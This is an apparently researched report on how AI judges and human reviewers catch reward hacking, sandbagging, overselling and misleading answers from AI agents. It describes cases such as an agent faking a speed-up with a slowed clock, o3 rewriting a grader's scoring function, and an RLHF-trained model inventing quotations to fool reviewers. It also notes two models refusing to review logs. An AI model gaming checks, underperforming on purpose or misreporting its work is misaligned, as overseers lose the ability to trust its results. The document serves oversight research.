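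CAISI deliberately made its first draft rubrics too broad. It told judges to flag every internet search, for example, or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. Researchers then read the flagged transcripts and narrowed the rubric. Starting broad makes sense because researchers see every false alarm, whereas a missed case stays hidden unless someone happens to find it another way. Transcripts on which the three models disagreed also helped, since the disagreement often came from an unclear rule. CAISI kept the human verdicts to test later versions of the rubric against them. It has since contributed these lessons to a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the joint paper includes case studies built with the open-source tool Inspect Scout.

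For its simpler judge, METR splits each transcript into chunks, repeats the first five messages in every chunk to provide the task context, and prompts the judge for a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. Chunking keeps each input short, but the judge may miss cheating whose steps are spread across chunks. Giving the judge the whole transcript at once can also lead to misses. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites Martin and Roger's finding that frontier models miss subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions follow 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity.

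### Detection rates on labelled transcripts

To measure a judge, researchers need transcripts whose correct verdict they already know. METR built the MALT dataset for this purpose. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and found 1,014 to be benign and 1,676 to show a behaviour of interest. METR presumes the other 8,229 are benign, though an estimated 6% of those labels are wrong. It tested its judges only on the reviewed transcripts.

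Most of the 1,676 come from runs in which METR instructed a model to misbehave, mainly by sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Instructions to reward hack did not work very well, so the results for reward hacking depend on 103 natural cases, in which models tried unprompted to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. In one case, an agent had to make a training script run faster while still training the model. It made the script link to the existing reference model and present that as the result. METR found such cases by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "hack" and "exploit", and running an automatic classifier. A person then confirmed each one.

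The best judge, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 on reward hacking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of bad cases from good ones. If we pick one gamed and one benign transcript at random, the judge gives the gamed one the higher score 96% of the time. AUROC does not determine where to set the threshold for flagging a transcript. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best judges caught between 80% and 90% of bad transcripts, and the top figure for reward hacking was 87%. That figure comes from only 103 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

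Some of the cheats that judges missed were surprisingly crude. One agent, asked to make a program faster, instead replaced the system clock with one that ran at a thousandth of normal speed. A comment in its code described this as shrinking the notion of time seen by the scorer. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the transcript 0 and wrote that the agent had improved the program without "mocking timers".

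METR warns that its natural cases are few and not very diverse, that its prompted cases are often too obvious, and that models could learn to hide their behaviour better than those in MALT did. It considers a good result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. METR found the natural cases by searching for strange scores and telltale words. This method picks up conspicuous cheating, so the 87% probably overstates how much subtle cheating the same judge would catch.

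Newer models do well on the same test. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran it in October with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every judge recognised a case in which OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software library with the grader and rewrote the scoring function to pass everything, but the judges missed some trickier cases. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review the logs, and Hall and Thompson left them out rather than change METR's prompt.

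OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 detected 98% of reward hacking. GPT-5 was also the best judge in METR's original test, where no judge exceeded 87% at the 5% setting. Better models therefore can't explain the whole improvement, and differences in the sample or set-up probably explain some of it. OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%.

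Hall and Thompson conclude that current judges are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but cannot feasibly catch nearly every instance of it.

A judge's accuracy can also vary widely between kinds of transcripts, even when its average is good. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combined existing datasets into one benchmark and tested six fairly cheap models as judges on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.962 and was right 93% of the time. But on MALT and TRACE, two datasets of agents using tools over many steps, the four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and their detection rates were about 25 to 28 points lower.

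The datasets differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which difference explains the results. In the largest of the easier datasets, the prompt states a metric that the model can exploit, which gives the judge a strong hint. The benchmark also leaves out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, which excludes the hardest agent runs. EvilGenie's judges, which made few mistakes, had an even easier job because they read one problem and one short program at a time.

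### Whether the judge needs the written reasoning

METR also hid the agents' written reasoning from the judges. This clearly hurt the detection of sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. METR's explanation is that a reward hack has to appear in the agent's actions. For example, an agent must issue a command to overwrite a scoring function, even if it doesn't write down why. But a model that fails on purpose may reveal this only in its reasoning. The comparison is weak because few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning.

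Quan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a wider range of examples and found that the effect depends on the judge. The table gives AUROC for three models. The first row covers 4,988 examples and the other two cover 800.

| Judge | Full transcript | Reasoning removed | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.779 | 0.849 | 0.655 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.588 |

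The smallest judge did better without the reasoning, perhaps because the extra text distracted it or the agent's justifications misled it. The strongest judge did slightly worse without it. All three did badly when given only the reasoning, which fits METR's view that most of the evidence is in the actions and answers.

That view applies to hacks that leave a trace. In the leap-year task, deliberate gaming and an honest mistake can produce identical code. A judge could tell them apart only from the reasoning, and neither experiment had enough such cases to measure how much reading the reasoning helps.

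Another way to prepare a transcript is to have a model first pick out the most suspicious passages and then judge only those. Qwen 3.5 Flash did almost as well this way (AUROC 0.958) as with the full text, but its AUROC dropped to 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano chose the passages for it. Using a cheaper model to select passages for a stronger one saves money, but the stronger model can't judge anything the cheaper one misses.

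### Honest failures and unfamiliar exploits

Most of these tests compare gamed transcripts with clean ones. In practice, it is harder to distinguish cheating from ordinary failure, since both can produce a higher score than the work deserves. Kezendirane built a small task to measure that distinction. An agent must match orders against delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders in its chosen scope that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing difficult orders from the scope or by marking orders complete without doing the work.

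The 60 runs, all by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, included 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. The judges saw the full log of actions and an automatically extracted list of state changes. A program replayed each run and undid the suspected manipulation to see whether the score fell. If the agent had only recorded two wrong quantities, there was nothing to undo and the score stayed the same.

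| Check | Cheating caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, cheating defined by its effect | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cheating defined as the two known exploits | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, defined by effect | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, defined as the two known exploits | 6 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, no language model | 14 | 1 |

The weaker judge missed most of the cheating under one prompt and flagged more than half of the honest failures under another. The stronger judge was much better at telling cheating from honest failure, although 14 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The fixed rules did better than both judges. They check for exactly the two exploits that Kezendirane already knew about, so a language model is worth using only if it finds something the rules don't cover.

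Kezendirane also tested a third exploit that no rule or prompt mentioned. In these scripted runs, the agent added irrelevant orders to its scope and completed them, which raised its completion rate without advancing the real task. Gemini flagged none of the first five runs or the 25 further ones, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. It usually described the padding correctly but did not connect it to the score, and classified the run as an incomplete task.

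The weaker Llama judge scored better when given the full log, flagging all 25 further gamed runs and none of 25 honest ones that looked similar. But its explanations described things that had not happened, such as the agent removing required orders from the scope. When it also received the list of state changes, it flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs. In the first five runs, it cited the message where the padding occurred, so a reviewer who checked that message would have found the exploit, though trusting the explanation would have led them to look for the wrong thing.

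Judges also tend to believe the agent. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent operating a computer has completed its task. Two-thirds of all errors were incomplete tasks accepted as successes, and this was the most common error for every judge. The verdicts depended much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so a failed run that ended with a claim of success was particularly likely to pass. Hall and Thompson quote a similar warning from METR, whose AI analysts in an incident investigation often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. Instructing the judge in the rubric to look for evidence of completion and ignore the final summary can counter some of this, though *OSReward* did not test that remedy.

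Comparing transcripts may also help judges detect hacks. According to Kezendirane, the study that introduced TRACE found that the best judge detected 63% of hacks when it could compare several transcripts and 45% when it saw them one at a time.

### From flags to gamed answers

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 transcripts, 2% of which are gamed. Like the hypothetical check described earlier, it catches 90% of the gamed transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

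| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The precision is 180 out of 670, or 27%, so a human reviewer has to read almost four flagged transcripts on average to find each gamed one. But the judge cuts the number of transcripts to review from 10,000 to 670, and gamed transcripts are 13 times as common among those 670 as in the whole set. The 9,330 transcripts that nobody reads contain 20 gamed ones, about one in 470.

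When only 2% of transcripts are gamed, reducing false alarms raises precision far more than improving the detection rate does. Even a judge that caught all 200 gamed transcripts would have a precision of only 29%. If the detection rate stayed at 90%, a false-alarm rate of 2% would raise precision to 48%, and 0.5% would raise it to 79%. In practice, a stricter threshold also misses more gamed transcripts. METR notes that its judges have significant room for improvement where evaluators can accept only a very small number of false alarms.

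A base rate of 2% is realistic for some real-world use. Zhang surveyed 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, looking for two behaviours. Overselling means claiming that work is more complete or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion means weakening review or oversight without the user's permission. In sessions from a public dataset called SWE-chat, severe overselling occurred in 1.8% and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. In Transluce's own traffic, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. These figures are only a rough guide to the rate of gamed answers, because they exclude milder cases and neither behaviour is identical to giving a gamed answer.

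At Transluce's rate of 0.1%, the judge in the example above would flag 9 gamed transcripts and about 500 honest ones, a precision under 2%.

Zhang's study also suggests that a 5% false-alarm rate is avoidable, at least for a narrow target. Its figures also came from an AI judge. Claude Fable drafted the judge's rubric from a description and annotated examples, and the team reviewed and rewrote it by hand, taking care especially to avoid false positives in severe cases. Under the rubric, the judge decides whether the behaviour is present, whether that is hard to decide, and whether the case is severe, meaning that it was flagrant or had serious consequences. The judge reported severe overselling in 0.1% of Transluce's 3,627 sessions, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much higher than 0.1%. A judge that flags only severe cases will miss more of the mild ones.

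### Trading misses for false alarms

Any single judge can catch more misbehaviour by flagging more answers, but it will then tend to flag more benign ones too. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a weaker version of this trade-off between different judges. They tested 22 models on 3,010 examples, pairing each example of misbehaviour with a benign one for the same request. The misbehaviour included harmful or insecure answers, reasoning that gave in to a misleading hint, and gaming of the task's specification. For the gaming examples, two experts had to agree that the model had pursued apparent success at the expense of the real task.

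Judges with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54), but there were many exceptions. Some models, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast, kept both rates fairly low, and many others were worse than a competitor on both. Choosing a better model can therefore lower both rates, whereas changing the threshold can only lower one by raising the other.

Asking judges for evidence also has drawbacks. One version of the prompt required a judge that reported misbehaviour to quote the passage that proved it. For harmful and insecure answers, this reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that judges over-interpret suspicious text when they have to find something to quote. For specification gaming, the requirement mainly made the judges differ more from each other. CAISI's judges also have to give message numbers, which help the human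 reader but could encourage the same mistake. CAISI's lists of what not to flag are a sensible precaution.

Training a judge on known exploits may make it worse at recognising new ones. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code, and its miss rate on similar examples fell from 59% to zero. The same model then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on all 153,581 examples in their collection, it missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. Quan and colleagues had better results when they trained a model of similar size on five datasets and tested it on the sixth. AUROC improved for five of the six held-out datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other.

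### Estimating how common gaming is

Hall and Thompson's preference for using judges to estimate prevalence has a simple mathematical basis. If d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, a base rate of b leads the judge to flag a share

q = b·d + (1 − b)·f

of all transcripts. Solving for the base rate gives

b = (q − f) / (d − f)

In the example with 10,000 transcripts, the judge flags 6.7%, so the formula gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%. This is correct, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which flags are right.

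When gaming is rare, however, most flags are false alarms, so a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the real rate is 5% but the evaluator assumes 4%, the formula gives 3.1% instead of 2%. If the evaluator assumes 6%, it gives 0.8%. A false-alarm rate measured on one set of tasks can easily be wrong by a percentage point on another.

A more reliable method is to have people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts. If they read 100 of the 670 and find 27 gamed, the total among the flags is probably between about 130 and 240. Dividing that total by the judge's detection rate accounts for the gamed transcripts it missed. This estimate doesn't depend on the assumed false-alarm rate, but it still requires that the human verdicts are right and that the detection rate applies to the kinds of gaming actually present. If the judge never recognises a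 new exploit, the estimate will omit it too.

### Errors that judges share

Pooling several judges helps only as far as they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for a panel of nine models on 1,000 items with known answers. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set. By the same formula, three judges would be worth about 1.7, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. Three reviewers, as in CAISI's tool, therefore provide a good part of the possible benefit. The figures come from a different task, so they may not carry over exactly to cheating.

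Choosing judges from different companies makes sense. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models that rated the severity of failures in 2,904 coding transcripts. Apollo had inserted the failures, such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions, into real sessions. Errors correlated strongly among Claude models (up to 0.78) and almost as strongly between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (0.76). Gemini models showed no such pattern. Averaging ratings from different models consistently worked better than averaging repeated ratings from one model, and two cheap models together often outperformed one expensive model.

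A panel improved only slightly on the best single judges. Claude Opus 4.8 alone ranked the transcripts with a correlation of 0.90 to the reference ratings. Adding the best GPT and Gemini partners raised this to 0.92 but increased the cost per transcript from $0.42 to $0.89. Apollo selected these combinations on the same data that it used to evaluate them, which inflates the panel's results. The reference ratings also came from a longer pipeline of language models, so the comparison would not reveal an error common to all the models, although Apollo's researchers agreed with the ratings in 99 of the 100 cases they checked.

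Different types of judges may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing uncertain cases from one type to the other helped little.

A judge can also make the same error as the model it is judging, which is the more serious problem for wrong answers that look right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had strong models grade others on multiple-choice questions. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have chosen the same one. Some judges especially overrated models from their own company. In the leap-year task, a judge that also treats every year divisible by four as a leap year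 will approve the faulty function with high confidence. Giving the judge the intended solution, as CAISI does, reduces this risk because the judge no longer has to solve the task itself.

There is mixed evidence that judges favour work because it is their own. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, two of the three judges also scored their own runs. Grok 4.5 showed almost no bias, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the strictest of the three, was markedly less strict with itself. Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same company, second of nine models, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. That could be favouritism or a difference of opinion about quality. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) did not detect a preference among judges for their own model's text. It also cites a comparison of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers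 and nine favoured the other model's.

Using a judge from another company is an easy precaution, but it doesn't protect against errors that most models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring the error rate separately for each pair of judge and judged model, using answers already known to be right or wrong.

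## What human reviewers catch without help

Human reviewers may notice errors that tests and AI judges miss, especially if they know the subject well. But they often have only a few minutes per answer, so they can't check everything. They read quickly, check some details, try a few examples and otherwise go by whether the answer seems sound, and each of these habits lets certain errors through.

### How people check an answer

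In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had ten programmers think aloud while judging assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that checks a function's result and raises an error if the result breaks a rule. Most participants read the English description of the function first and then looked for each requirement in the assertion.

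This works well for omissions. Participants noticed when an assertion left out the requirement that all inputs be integers. It works badly when every requirement seems to be there but one is subtly wrong. One function in the study returns the values that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The faulty assertion covers shared values, sorting and counting, but it keeps duplicates from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it requires [1, 1] instead of [1]. In a larger experiment, only 10% of the people who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong.

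Trying that example would have exposed the mistake, but participants mostly used such counterexamples to confirm a suspicion. In 14 of the 18 cases where a counterexample helped them reject an assertion, they already doubted it for another reason. Reviewers may therefore never test an answer that looks fine against a difficult example. Intuition was even less reliable. Participants relied on it at least partly in 12 of their 50 verdicts, and seven of those were wrong.

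Reviewers who can run a program also write tests, but only a few easy ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found in a pilot study that their reviewers wrote 2.4 tests per program on average and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. By the formula for hidden tests, three random tests have an 86% chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of inputs. Easy inputs probably do worse than random ones, because they rarely include the edge cases where programs tend to fail. For example, a reviewer who tests the leap-year function only on 2023 and 2024 will approve a version that just checks whether the year is divisible by four.

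Readers can also miss errors that are detectable from the text alone. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 short answers by GPT-5 to critical-thinking questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact, so the two didn't match. Participants recognised only 25% to 54% of the wrong answers, depending on length, and accepted 71% to 81% of the correct ones. They did best on wrong answers of medium length, but there were only seven wrong answers across three lengths, so the particular questions could easily explain the difference.

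The larger experiment by Kaufman and colleagues gives the clearest baseline. They showed 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, a mixture of correct and incorrect assertions for simple functions. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. If half of all assertions are incorrect, one that such a reviewer accepts has only a 59% chance of being correct. Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

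Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall, and incomplete ones may have lowered it. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% without a comment, and they felt more confident. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) also found no benefit. Its 19 participants judged answers with 84% accuracy when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw a justification, though the sample is too small to show that justifications do harm.

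### Training a model on what reviewers approve

Nobody had trained a model to get those assertions past a reviewer. Wen and colleagues studied what happens when training rewards a model for answers that people would approve. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model imitates human judgements, and then had people judge the model's answers.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Reviewers saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests.

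The 35 reviewers for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The ten for the programming task were students with Python experience. Wen and colleagues had recruited 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. They also paid reviewers more for correct verdicts.

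The models were small even for their time, with seven billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model built from human verdicts on similar arguments and another with a general reward model built from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated their reviewers' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Passing those tests predicted a reviewer's verdict almost as well as another reviewer's verdict did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63.

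The table shows the results before and after training on 250 questions per task.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | barely changed | barely changed | barely changed |
| Answers that reviewers approved | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
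| Wrong-acceptance rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, reviewers ended up less accurate than a coin toss. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the wrong-acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each setting had roughly 100 such questions, so the 18-point rise on programs has a margin of error of about 13 points. Nine of the ten programming reviewers made more errors after the model was trained, but with so few reviewers the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evidence from the reading task is stronger (p = 0.003 for both rewards).

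Reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models got more answers right and the wrong-acceptance rate rose much less.

The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the reviewer cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked genuine quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. These are hard to refute in three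 minutes because the reviewer has to find the passage that contradicts them.

Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the reviewer's first test, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program fooled the reviewer. The trained model's code was also more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so reviewers gave up trying to understand it and relied on their tests. It also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

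Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears. This may be because a sleeper agent has learned to distinguish good code from sabotage, while a model that has only learned to pass easy tests may not internally represent a wrong program as wrong.

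### How much of the result survives criticism

The main published criticism, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, is about how the models were trained. During training, the reading model saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged this too little to answer the question in 86% to 89% of cases. The reward models did not see the passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and then argued for it.

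They then repeated the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to 50%, no better than guessing. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original effect therefore depends on both the missing text and details of the set-up.

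Chandna and colleagues' critique is incomplete because they did not repeat the human reviews or the version with the task-specific reward. On programming, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming effect.

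In a reply in a longer version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. They argue that real reviewers can't check a long article in a few minutes either, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. This is a reasonable case for studying weak supervision, but it fits poorly with the original paper, which described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and did not mention the missing passages.

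The human verdicts are valid regardless of how the models came to write their answers. Even before training, reviewers accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong reading answers and 30% of the wrong programs. Kaufman and colleagues found a rate of 51%, and Friedman and colleagues found 46% to 75%, so such rates seem normal for plausible wrong answers, including ones from a much newer model. The experiment also shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But it is weak evidence that this happens in ordinary training, where the reward model can usually see the relevant text.

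The programming result has held up better, but the reward was almost the same as the reviewers' own check. It suggests what to expect when a developer trains on a few easy tests and a reviewer then applies a few more of the same kind. Stronger models could solve many of these problems honestly, leaving less to gain from fooling anyone, but they may also be more convincing when they are wrong.

### What maintainers reject

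The reviewers in these experiments were judging unfamiliar material, but in March 2026 METR published a study of reviewers who know the code well. Four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. Five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the changes to attempt tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The main comparison used only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted the rest as rejected. Maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written a change.

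METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval therefore scored 50%. After this correction, the models' scores from the maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

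With only 47 reference changes, the true approval rate for human work could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The correction also assumes that maintainers never approve a bad change. Suppose they approve 34% of the changes that pass the tests and 68% of acceptable changes. If they never approve a bad change, 34% / 68% = 50% of the changes that pass are acceptable. If they approve one bad change in ten, that share is (34% − 10%) / (68% − 10%) = 41%, by the same formula used to estimate a base rate from an AI judge's flags. The study has no independent measure of correctness, so we can't tell from it how many faults the maintainers missed.

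The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: they did not fix the problem, they broke other code, or they had poor style or structure. Functional faults, which the maintainers caught after the tests had missed them, made up "a meaningful chunk" of rejections, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. These faults became more common between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Claude Opus 4 more often produced working code of poor quality.

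Style is partly a matter of taste, as a software executive argues in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), but taste in the finishing touches can't explain the whole gap. METR repeated the analysis, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this looser standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. For comparison, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated that about 11% of passing patches on the same benchmark were wrong. Their sample and tools were different, but the contrast suggests that many of the rejected changes worked.

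METR stresses that the agents had one attempt and could not respond to feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally have. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet.

### Time and expertise

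Reviewers seem to catch more errors when they take longer. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, people who correctly rejected an assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who wrongly accepted one took 97. This doesn't prove that a slower review would have caught the error, since people may slow down once they notice something odd. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) is more convincing because it varied the time available, and it found that participants with sufficient time were better at evaluating sources. Constant access to an AI model reduced part of this benefit. Among participants with enough time, those with constant access scored 34% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44% for those with no access.

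Time also determines which checks people attempt. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of published papers. Several remarked that an AI reviewer had opened the paper's code, which human reviewers rarely do. One said doing so regularly would take too long. A reviewer who doesn't open the code would miss an error in it, however expert they were.

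Experienced programmers say they read more carefully, but it is less clear that they catch more. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99% had accepted code that turned out to have a subtle bug. More experienced respondents said they read more carefully, though the correlation was modest (0.27). In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75% of the experienced open-source developers said they read every line.

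Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience, skill in Python or practice with assertions predicted accuracy. Each participant judged only ten assertions, so the study could have missed a small effect. It also tested general programming skill, whereas METR's maintainers knew a particular project, and that knowledge may help in ways that years of experience do not.

There is little direct evidence on fatigue. Kaufman and colleagues limited their experiment to ten assertions, or 45 to 60 minutes, because participants in a pilot began to lose attention after that. METR found no sign that its maintainers became stricter or more lenient in later rounds, but it could not check whether they became less accurate.

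### Disagreement between reviewers

Human reviewers, like AI judges, share some of their mistakes, which limits what a second reviewer adds. In Wen and colleagues' study, reviewers accepted 48% of wrong programs after the model was trained. At that rate, two reviewers whose mistakes were independent would both accept 23% of wrong programs. But verdicts from different reviewers had a correlation of 0.63. If that also holds among the wrong programs alone, both would accept about 39%. The true figure may be lower, since part of the correlation comes from reviewers agreeing about which programs are good.

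Experts also disagree more often on cases where language models disagree with each other. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), two experts classifying texts gave the same label 93% of the time when the models agreed, but 60% of the time when the models disagreed. Disagreement among cheap AI judges could help a developer find the answers that need more than one expert.

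Better instructions can reduce some of this disagreement. *How2Everything* (2026) asked people to find critical failures in written instructions, such as a missing step that ruins the result. Agreement was poor at first (0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). After the researchers refined the procedure and used a short test to choose the three best annotators, each annotator agreed with the others on 85% to 88% of examples. However, reviewers can agree and still be wrong, because those who follow the same rule will all miss whatever it leaves out.

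### Trusting the machine too much

People may also rely on an AI system more than its record justifies. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered difficult science and logic questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn to distrust the assistant that was always wrong.

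Jones and colleagues also found that people started with high trust and lost it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. They trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% compared with 65%). The effect may be weaker for people reviewing finished answers, because a live conversation was much more persuasive than a plain statement of the answer. Participants in at least the first experiment were students rather than trained reviewers.

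Professional programmers say they are wary of AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 code reviewers, 65% initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that reviewers at all levels of experience were less willing to accept AI-written changes without an explanation, even after the changes had passed the automatic tests.

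Programmers seem less strict in practice. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI-written changes meant to tidy up existing code and found that projects had merged 73.5% of them. Many of the merged changes introduced new code-quality warnings, and some triggered security warnings that nobody visibly discussed. Warnings don't always indicate real faults, so these findings don't show how many of the changes were bad.

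Being more suspicious of every answer does little for accuracy by itself, because a stricter reviewer also rejects more good answers. To learn which answers deserve suspicion, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong, and in ordinary work they often don't. A developer could give them that feedback by mixing answers already known to be right or wrong into their queue and telling them afterwards which ones they misjudged. This would also measure how often each reviewer accepts wrong answers, if the planted errors are as subtle as the real ones.

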